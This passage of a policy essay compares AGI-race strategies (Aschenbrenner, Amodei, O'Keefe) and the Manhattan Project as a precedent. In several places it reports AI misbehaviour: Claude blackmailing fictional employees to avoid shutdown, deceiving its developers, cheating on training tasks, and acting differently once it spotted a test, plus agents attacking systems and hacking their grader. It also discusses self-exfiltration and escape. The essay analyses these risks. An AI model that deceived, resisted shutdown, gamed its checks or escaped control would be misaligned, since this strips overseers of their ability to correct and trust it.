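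These steps may not be as small as the plan requires. Large training runs took months in 2024, so Aschenbrenner thinks a laboratory in a hurry might do only one or a few during the whole intelligence explosion. It would collect improvements from small experiments and apply them all at once. He calls this "kind of scary" because each new model could be a large jump beyond the last. Developers would have no intermediate model to test whether their methods still worked.

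A slower start to automated AI research would help with superalignment. In one of Aschenbrenner's schedules, AI systems make AI research up to twice as fast in 2026 or 2027. A year later they do more than 90% of the work and at least triple the pace, and in 2028 or 2029 they reach ten times the human pace. On that schedule, people would have a year or two to work with automated researchers and check their results before the fastest period began.

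Since he expects some alignment failures along the way, Aschenbrenner also wants further layers of defense to keep them from becoming catastrophes.

### Where the plan rests on assumption

In the second stage, developers would ask AI systems how to align AI systems, and could trust the answers only if the first stage had succeeded. *Situational Awareness* raises this problem, asking whether systems that might be misaligned would be honest about their alignment research. A misaligned system could recommend a method that looked sound but left its successor misaligned too.

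AI systems can produce bad research unintentionally, so *Can we safely automate alignment research* starts with the problems of evaluating systems that are not scheming. It distinguishes between evaluating research and evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI system and how its developers made it. People usually combine the two, as when they trust a surprising result more because they know the laboratory it came from. Both would be difficult for automated alignment research, because the work might be too advanced for people to judge and the system that produced it would be new.

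The volume of research would be a problem even if people could understand all of it. Aschenbrenner imagines automated researchers that each do a year's work in a few days. If a million of them each wrote one alignment paper in that time, reading the papers at two hours each would take two million hours, or about a thousand years of full-time work for one person. Another million papers would arrive within days. Other AI systems would have to do most of the reading, so developers would have to trust those systems as well.

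Alignment research would also have to keep pace with research that makes AI systems more capable. Aschenbrenner thinks it might not, because progress in capability is easier to measure and so may be easier for AI systems to automate, and because an international race would push laboratories to put capability first. His account of the intelligence explosion suggests a third reason. He thinks computing power for experiments will probably be the main constraint on automated researchers, and alignment experiments would need some of the same computers. He therefore wants laboratories to be ready to give alignment a large fraction of their computing power.

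Developers would quickly use up a lead if automation sped up alignment research less than capability research. If it made capability research ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner expects, but alignment research only five times faster, ten years of capability progress would take one year and ten years of alignment work would take two. If both were needed before the next system was safe to build, developers would have to wait an extra year for the alignment work.

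Aschenbrenner writes that developers will need reliable measurements of alignment to know whether they can safely continue or must wait, and that the science of measuring it "is still in its infancy." He imagines developers who catch a system misbehaving in a test and adjust the training until the misbehavior stops. Their automated researchers then report that the alignment scores look good. The developers still don't know whether they have corrected the system or only taught it to pass the test, and they have no theory for predicting whether the result will hold for a system 100 times more powerful.

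Even a clear warning would be useful only if leaders were willing to act on it, and *Situational Awareness* contains little evidence that they would be. Aschenbrenner writes that no laboratory had shown much willingness to accept a costly delay for safety, and he dismisses their safety committees as "pretty meaningless". This is one of his reasons for wanting a government project, but a government would face the same choice under pressure from a foreign rival. It could order every American laboratory to stop, which no single company could do, but his case also assumes that it would give that order.

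### His optimism and his warnings

Aschenbrenner describes himself as "incredibly bullish on the technical tractability of the superalignment problem." He sees many promising experiments that nobody has tried. He also thinks deep learning has turned out better than some people feared a decade earlier, because models often learn what their developers meant rather than some perverse alternative. Readable reasoning and simple lie detectors give him hope for the first AGIs. He thinks there is a "pretty reasonable shot" that the methods for somewhat-superhuman systems will mostly work.

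The same chapter ends with the warning "We're counting way too much on luck here." Aschenbrenner thought there were perhaps a few dozen serious researchers working on the problem, and he was not sure a laboratory would notice if a model copied itself out of the laboratory's computers. In a footnote he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", though it might be the only one available.

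These statements are consistent, because his optimism is mostly about whether the problem can be solved, and he mainly fears that people will handle it badly in a hurry. But his optimism does not extend to the second stage. A "pretty reasonable shot" at aligning the first systems is well short of the confidence he demands before each later step, and he cautions against assuming that good behavior in current models will continue in vastly superhuman ones. In his closing chapter he calls the risks "manageable" but adds that "improvising won't cut it". Muddling through differs from improvising only if researchers have prepared good tests and agreed on red lines beforehand, which by his own account they had not yet done.

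### What the lead has to pay for

Aschenbrenner relies on the lead to provide time if alignment takes longer than hoped. A country two years ahead could take the six-month pause he suggests and stay well ahead, but a country only two months ahead would end the same pause four months behind. At the pace he forecasts, four months of an intelligence explosion would equal more than three years of ordinary progress, and he believes a gap of months could decide a war. He therefore expects that a country with a two-month lead would almost certainly not pause, whatever the results of its alignment tests.

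Aschenbrenner offers six months only as an example of a useful delay. He does not estimate how long the alignment work would take or explain why half a year would be enough, so his figures show that a two-year lead would allow such a delay, but not whether the lead would be long enough to solve alignment. In a footnote, he says he also wants the lead to allow time to direct AI systems toward defense after someone invents a new weapon of mass destruction, and time for leaders to make sound decisions. Elsewhere he warns that the United States might reach AGI before it could protect the model's weights, and would then have to wait for better security or risk handing the system to China. If those needs had already taken 18 months, a six-month pause for alignment would use up the rest of the two-year lead.

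Aschenbrenner describes a similar situation in *The Project*, his chapter on the government program, where the developers have ambiguous test results and learn that China has stolen the weights. He ends the example by asking "what should we do?" but does not answer, arguing only that making such a choice will require a serious chain of command. He does not say what the United States should do if it has used up its lead and alignment is still unsolved, either in that chapter, in his chapters on alignment and the race, or in his closing remarks.

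His other arguments leave few choices, since he rejects a unilateral pause, expects a treaty to fail in a close race, and would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. A government that followed all of this advice would have to build the next system without good evidence that it could control that system.

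## The entente strategy and other lab leaders' case for a democratic lead

Amodei also wants democracies to lead in AI and to use part of that lead to build AI systems more carefully. Under his plan, private companies keep building the systems, and governments protect the lead mainly by keeping advanced chips out of China. He has restated the plan in several essays since 2024, which treat alignment quite differently. In September 2026 he changed his mind about whether the companies should slow down.

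### The bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace*

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, describes the good that AI could do in medicine and other fields. Amodei writes about "powerful AI" rather than AGI, and means something well beyond AGI, which only has to match people. He defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology*, a sequel from January 2026, repeats the definition.

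Amodei saw no reason to expect powerful AI to favor democracy by itself, since better surveillance and propaganda would help autocrats. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies tries to gain a clear advantage in AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure the AI supply chain, scale up its systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

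Once ahead, the coalition would offer a share in the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, and it would back the offer with military superiority. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become more isolated, until even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest than facing a stronger opponent. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace.

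Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up that year, and for a while democracies had no rival of comparable strength. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, and Amodei thought a lasting advantage in AI might make that come true.

Amodei wrote in a footnote that he took the name "entente strategy" from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organization, and that the paper set out roughly the same plan. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed. The word "entente" is best known from the Triple Entente of Britain, France and Russia. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that the alliances of that period ended in the First World War.

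The 2024 strategy contains no step in which anyone solves alignment. Amodei says at the start of the essay that he is describing a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". That is a fair assumption in an account of what AI could do for people, but a much larger one in a plan for gaining military superiority, because the fast scaling it calls for leaves less time for safety work. Like Aschenbrenner's deal, the bargain would fail if the coalition could not control its own AI.

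### Two proposals from July 2024

Altman had made a similar case three months earlier, in the *Washington Post* on July 25, 2024. He saw "no third option" besides AI led by the United States and its allies, who would spread its benefits, and AI that authoritarian governments would use to extend their power.

Altman asked for better security against the theft of model weights and training data, and for many more data centers and power plants, which OpenAI needed. He also wanted clear American rules on exports and foreign investment in AI, and new international institutions to set norms for its development. These might resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, and might include a fund to help countries build computing capacity if they accepted democratic rules for AI. He thought this would require continuing talks with China. In the article, Altman treated safety as a subject for these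 institutions and did not propose slowing development for it.

The same month, Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy and legal questions at OpenAI, published a proposal that puts more emphasis on safety. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) asks member states to regulate advanced AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits widely, and stop nonmembers from developing or acquiring dangerous systems. Sharing the benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and keeping chips from nonmembers would stop them from undercutting the rules.

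A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI systems. The threat has some force because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them.

O'Keefe writes that nobody knows how to solve all AI safety problems, and that existing methods may fail once people can no longer judge an AI system's behavior. He proposes testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, with clear rules on whether and how a developer may release a model that has them. This would not solve alignment, but it would let one member hold back a dangerous system without falling behind another, since both would follow the same rules. In his 2024 essay, Amodei proposes controlling the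 chip supply to gain an advantage over rivals, whereas O'Keefe would control it mainly to enforce a safety standard.

O'Keefe thinks the proposal works best if private companies do most of the development. Governments may regulate companies strictly but go easier on their own military projects, so a government AGI project would weaken the arrangement. He also leaves open whether only democracies could join. If China built its own advanced chips, the threat of cutting it off would lose its force, and the agreement would be much weaker without China.

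### Misalignment in the January 2026 essay

Amodei discusses alignment at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks the reader to imagine being a national security advisor when a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears. He says the advisor should first ask what the country itself wants. He calls the danger that it is hostile "autonomy risk" and lists it first among five kinds of risk from AI.

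Developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat, so Amodei rejects the view that a model trained to follow instructions has no reason to do anything dangerous unprompted. He also rejects the opposite view, that training will inevitably produce models that seek power because power helps with almost any task and a model trained on many tasks will learn this. He thinks this argument wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests that models instead pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from.

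Amodei himself worries that training is unpredictable and produces many kinds of odd behavior. Some of it will be persistent and some will be destructive, and in a very capable model that combination could threaten everyone. Even without seeking power, the model might decide it is playing a video game in which it must defeat all other players, or take a moral idea to an extreme.

His evidence comes partly from experiments on Anthropic's model, Claude. Researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and it deceived and undermined the company's employees. In another experiment, they told it that it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the switch. In a third, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated and then behaved badly in other ways, as if it had concluded that it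 was a "bad person". The researchers solved this by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would reveal flaws in the tasks.

Critics object that such experiments trap the model in artificial situations. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training tasks. The experiments are good evidence that misaligned behavior can arise by accident, but they cannot show how often it would happen in use. Testing before release may not show this either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internals so that it treated a test as real use.

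Amodei proposes training models on a written "constitution" of values, using interpretability to check whether the training worked, monitoring models in use and publishing any problems, and having laws that bind every company. He thought that in 2026 Anthropic could train Claude to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution. He is optimistic that these measures together can deal with autonomy risk, and is most worried about the least responsible companies.

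The next part of the essay, on terrorism and biological weapons, begins by supposing that the autonomy problems "have been solved". In the case against China that follows, Amodei argues that if one country's military controlled the geniuses, a war against it would be like one between humans and mice. He therefore supports arming democracies with AI, while warning that they could turn it on their own citizens. The whole argument is about who controls the geniuses, so it holds only if they are under someone's control.

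### The odds Amodei gives

In the January essay, Amodei writes only that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization might be 10 to 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. His 2023 figure does not estimate how likely alignment is to fail, because it also covered people misusing AI and nations fighting over it.

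In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues against treating the risk of disaster as a fixed probability, as if developers were rolling dice. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. This is compatible with his earlier figures, which can be read as guesses about how well people will make those choices.

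### A buffer to spend on safety

Amodei returns to alignment at the end of the January essay, where he admits that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. He calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable." He argues that if one company stopped, others would soon build the same thing, and that even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no way to persuade those countries to stop or to enforce an agreement.

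Amodei did see a way to slow down a little. By refusing to sell China chips and the equipment for making them, democracies could delay its progress by a few years and use that time to build AI more carefully. Suppose democracies could build powerful AI in 2028, and China could do so in 2029 with American chips or in 2031 without them. Export controls would then let democracies take until 2030 and still finish first. Amodei doubts that the delay could last longer than a few years, because China will eventually make its own advanced chips.

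Aschenbrenner proposes using a lead the same way, but here the extra time comes from slowing the rival, so democracies would not have to race faster to get it. They would still have to agree to use the time for safety, even though their companies compete with one another. Amodei wanted common laws and industry standards to limit that competition, and complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation. The pressure was also growing. He thought AI might build its successors without human help within one or two years, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI already did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products.

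### Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on May 14, describes the best American models as at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expected AI to transform the economy and the balance of power. It thought the United States and its allies might secure that lead if they acted at once. The upper end of that range is the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner called healthy.

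The paper's main evidence is about computing power. It cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Another study estimated that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's whole AI sector. Anthropic argues that such an advantage grows over time, because researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

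The paper does not explain how an elevenfold advantage becomes a lead of 12 to 24 months. As a rough guide, if the computing power needed for leading models grows fourfold each year, a country with an eleventh as much would be about 21 months behind. If it grows tenfold, the country would be about a year behind. Both results fall within Anthropic's range, but they assume that the trailing country cannot make up the difference in other ways.

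According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have smuggled in American chips, used them remotely in data centers abroad, and trained on the outputs of American models. US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. At that time, American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule was meant to close that gap.

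Anthropic presents two scenarios for 2028. In the first, governments have closed these loopholes, and China doesn't match the abilities of 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030. Other countries prefer American AI, which strengthens the coalition, and the United States has more influence when it asks China to cooperate on safety. In the second, governments have done nothing or relaxed the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese data centers spread through poorer countries.

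To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic recommends three policies:

- tighter controls on chips, on foreign data centers and on chip-making equipment, with more money for enforcement;
- measures to punish and prevent the unauthorized distillation of American models;
- government support for exporting American AI.

All three would also help Anthropic's business, the last two most directly. That is a reason to check its figures, though Amodei makes the same case for chip controls in essays that also call for regulating his own company.

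On safety, the paper argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. Its examples are about misuse, and it never discusses misalignment or loss of control. A US government center found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety tests. These figures support the claim that American companies were more careful about misuse, but they don't show whether anyone could control a much more capable model. The January essay proposed using the lead to build AI carefully, whereas in the May paper the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms.

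### A change of mind about slowing down

Amodei took up loss of control again a month later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed mandatory tests for the most powerful models. Outside evaluators would test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The essay restates the entente as a coalition whose members share chips, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and coordinate these safety rules. Countries that are not democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally every country eventually would, which brings Amodei's plan closer to O'Keefe's.

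Blocking a model's release might come too late to stop an intelligence explosion, since a company can use the model for its own research before releasing it. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group might be able to take over the entire internet.

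Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek whatever agreement with authoritarian ones they could verify.

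He writes that coordinated pacing could provide this time without giving up the American lead. That would be difficult, because the year or two he wants for alignment is as long as the entire lead that Anthropic hoped to have by 2028. If the democracies alone slowed down by that much, they would use up the whole lead. Chinese companies might slow down somewhat too, because they would have fewer new American models to copy. Unless they do, the plan needs a longer lead or China's agreement.

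Amodei still opposes an American halt without China. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that in December Amodei supported a pause only if it was global, verifiable and included China. *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he doubted such a halt would last and preferred to slow AI through national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. He has therefore changed his mind about how fast democracies should develop AI, but still thinks they must stay ahead.

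Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the September plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but doubted that the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop alone, but asked why anyone should assume that it will still control AI if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

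### How it differs from a government project

Aschenbrenner's government project could order all the leading laboratories to stop for six months. Under the entente strategy, the companies remain private and compete, so the same delay requires either a law or an agreement among them. Amodei notes that some useful agreements would be legally difficult without government support. But outside evaluators and rival companies could challenge a decision to continue, which would be harder inside a secret state program.

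The two plans also protect the lead differently. Aschenbrenner relies on secrecy and military-grade lab security, because he expects China to build enough chips of its own. Amodei also supports strong security, but he considers chips the greatest bottleneck and thinks refusing to sell them to China is perhaps the most important single measure. His plan could therefore begin with existing export laws, and it depends more on how long China takes to catch up in chipmaking.

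Finally, Aschenbrenner expects that the United States will at some point have clearly won and be able to offer its rivals terms. In its May paper, Anthropic uses the word "race" but warns that the word can wrongly suggest a finish line. It expects a continuing contest for advantage. Amodei's essays are less consistent about whether there is a finish line. His "eternal 1991" would be a kind of finish, and in January he warned that a leader whose AI builds better AI might become very hard to catch.

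If the contest continues, democracies will need time to align each new generation of AI. A country with an 18-month lead that spends six months on safety has 12 months left, and after two more such delays it has none. It could keep delaying only if its lead grew again between delays, which is why much of the strategy depends on a lasting advantage in chips.

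## The Manhattan Project as a model for a government AGI program

Of the two plans, only Aschenbrenner's would put the government in charge of building superintelligence. He compares this effort to the Manhattan Project, the secret US Army program that designed and built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. His chapter on The Project includes a photograph of its leaders, General Leslie Groves and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and ends with "See you in the desert, friends", a reference to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. A congressional commission, an AI security firm and the White House have also made the comparison, though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

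### Who made the comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the history mainly to predict how the US government will behave. The physicist Leo Szilard saw well before most of his colleagues that an atomic bomb was possible, and they ignored his appeals for secrecy. In 1939 he drafted Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt, and the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which did very little. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. Szilard thought the government's slowness delayed the project by at least a year. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the American committee ignored their report for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be just as "late and hamfisted" about AGI, and then to move very fast once most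 scientists and officials agree that it is close.

He would not copy every part of the Manhattan Project. Congress and even the vice president did not know about it, and he writes that "we probably shouldn't repeat that here." Companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to own a finished one, so his proposed joint venture with the AI laboratories would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a program of this kind. He also cites the B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. Boeing built it and later bombers with the military, then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

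The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, proposed such a program in its annual report on November 19, 2024. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. It wanted long-term government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and asked the Pentagon to give AI supplies its top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created. The recommendation did not specify an amount of funding or mention alignment.

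In *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, an AI security firm, studied what a government project would need if Washington decided to have one. They concluded that the leading data centers were vulnerable to theft and sabotage, and that some could never be made secure enough once built. They also treated the AI itself as a security problem, because a project would have to contain a misbehaving system as well as keep out foreign agents.

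The Trump administration made the comparison in November 2025, when it launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. The executive order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and notes that the department and its national laboratories grew out of the wartime program (White House, 2025). *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the mission's scale to the Apollo moon program.

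The Genesis Mission is meant to apply AI to scientific research and leaves the leading laboratories in private hands, so it is not the program the commission asked for. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. This funding is about a seventh of the Manhattan Project's cost, adjusted for inflation.

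### Two billion dollars in secret

The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. In its most expensive year it used about 0.4% of US economic output. More than 90% of the money went into making the explosive material, mostly at enormous plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%. The workforce peaked at nearly 130,000 people in mid-1944, most of them construction workers, and around half a million people worked on the project in total.

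Very few of the project's workers knew what they were making. Groves allowed each person to know only what the job required. The War Department hid the spending inside the military budget, and officials did not tell a handful of congressional leaders what the money was for until 1944. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who ran a committee on waste in war contracts, began asking about Hanford. He stopped when the secretary of war told him it was part of a secret project. Truman became vice president without learning more, and he had his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

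Groves was less successful in keeping the secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the United States tested it. Theodore Hall, a physicist who began spying at 19, passed on information about the same design. Fuchs had come to America with the British team, which joined the project under the Quebec Agreement. Aschenbrenner proposes that agreement as a model for bringing in allies today.

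The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American one, on August 29, 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. Stolen designs alone were not enough, because the program still had to find uranium and build reactors.

### The German program and the end of the monopoly

The scientists who pressed for the bomb feared, with good reason, that Germany would build one first. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the work had shrunk to a small research program. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and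 no working reactor. The Manhattan Project did not slow down after this discovery, though its first test was still eight months away.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after he heard that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they were staying, many told him they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan.

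In June 1945 James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, also objected, in a memorandum to the government known as the Franck Report. They argued that neither secrecy nor buying up uranium could preserve the American monopoly for more than a few years. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would require, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. Five days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, told the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

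Officials disagreed widely about how long the lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, told the secretary of war in September 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought it might take 20. Bush and Conant were right, and Groves, who knew the project in the most detail, overestimated the lead by a factor of five. Any plan to use part of a lead for safety work depends on estimating how long that lead will last.

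The United States also tried something close to the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer after victory. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and it kept developing its own bomb. Aschenbrenner would make his offer only when the rival knew it could not catch up. Soviet leaders in 1946 thought they could catch up, and the United States, which had about nine bombs that summer, could not stop them. The failure of the Baruch Plan therefore counts against making such an offer from a modest lead, but it is weaker evidence about the overwhelming lead he has in mind.

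### What the bomb's builders could measure

By the time the Army took over, physicists knew what they were trying to make. A nuclear chain reaction depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. On December 2, 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago proved that a chain reaction was possible by running a reactor with *k* just over 1. A bomb needed a much higher *k*, which required enough of the right material. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Groves could measure how much his plants had produced, and the test in New Mexico in July 1945 had an unmistakable result.

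The director of an AGI program would have no such figure to report. The commission's AGI has to match people in every cognitive domain, while Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on AI that can do the job of an AI researcher, which might arrive years earlier. He predicts what models will be able to do from tenfold increases in effective compute, but there is no similar scale for alignment. The director of a crash program could therefore know roughly how fast its systems were becoming more capable without knowing whether control over them was keeping up.

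The wartime project had serious unknowns too. In 1944 the physicists found that plutonium from the Hanford reactors would start reacting too early in the gun-type bomb they had planned. Oppenheimer reorganized Los Alamos around a much harder design, which squeezed the plutonium with explosives. Nobody knew at first which uranium enrichment method would work, so Groves funded several at once. A government could likewise fund interpretability, scalable oversight and other alignment methods at once, with far more money than they receive now. This is probably the precedent's most useful lesson for safety. But Groves could tell which plants were succeeding by weighing and testing the uranium. An alignment program would first have to work out what counts as success, especially for systems whose answers people cannot check.

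### Who pays and who owns it

The US government paid for almost all of the Manhattan Project and owned the plants. DuPont built and ran Hanford in return for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government was the only buyer for the bomb, so there was no existing market to disrupt.

AI companies already have customers and investors. In late September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That funding round alone would come close to the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Anthropic's leaked plans for selling shares to the public set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. To buy both companies at those prices, the government would have to pay nearly a hundred times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

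The commission's request for public money misses the harder problem of gaining control of the laboratories, which can raise money without Washington's help. The government would have to persuade their shareholders, buy them out or compel them by law. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem by supposing that the companies will merge more or less voluntarily. He may be right that they would in an emergency, but the Manhattan Project doesn't show how, because Groves never had to take over an existing industry.

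### A weapon that does not act by itself

A finished atomic bomb does nothing until someone sets it off, so its owners control it by controlling people. They decide who may know how to build it and who may order its use, and they enforce those decisions with guards, locks and a chain of command. A superintelligence might pursue its own goals, so its builders would also have to control the system itself. The Harris brothers' concern with containing such a system has no real counterpart at Los Alamos.

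Theft could also do much more damage than it did in the Manhattan Project. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, and its engineers then spent four years producing the plutonium and building one. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished system and would need only enough computers to run it. If the system was misaligned, the thief would also face the alignment problem, perhaps without the tools or patience to deal with it.

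### The calculation on igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project faced one danger that resembles loss of control, a reaction that nobody could have stopped once it began. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told a small group at Berkeley that a fission bomb might become hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer was worried enough to go to Michigan and consult Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton said they had agreed to continue only if the chance of disaster was below about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had quickly found a mistake in Teller's reasoning, rejected this account and said the catastrophe was impossible.

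Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They compared the energy that the burning air would lose by radiation with the energy it would gain from fusion:

*S* = energy lost / energy gained

The reaction can spread only if *S* is less than 1. The three physicists deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts more readily than it probably does, and *S* still never fell below about 1.6. It reached that minimum at a temperature far above that of any fission bomb. Even so, they recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

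The calculation was convincing because it showed that the air could not burn in this way, whatever fission bomb design the physicists chose. Developers can similarly argue that a weak AI model cannot escape, whatever its goals, if it can neither break out of their computers nor persuade an employee to let it out. But this argument stops working as models improve. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at hacking and persuasion, so its developers could not assume it was unable to escape and would need good evidence that it would not try.

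Physicists had equations for both quantities in the ratio *S*, but no one has an equation that predicts what a trained model will try to do. Tests cannot replace such an equation, since they cover only some of the situations a model will meet. A comparable safety check would therefore need two things that do not yet exist: a way to read a model's goals without relying on its cooperation, and a theory that predicts how those goals will carry over to untested situations.

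Tegmark has proposed that AI companies estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. Publishing this figure would force a company to show its reasoning, but for now the figure would mostly reflect the judgment of whoever produced it. Compton's limit is far stricter than anything in the present debate. Aschenbrenner wants "extremely high confidence" before each tenfold increase in effective compute. If that meant 99%, each increase would carry a 1% risk, more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

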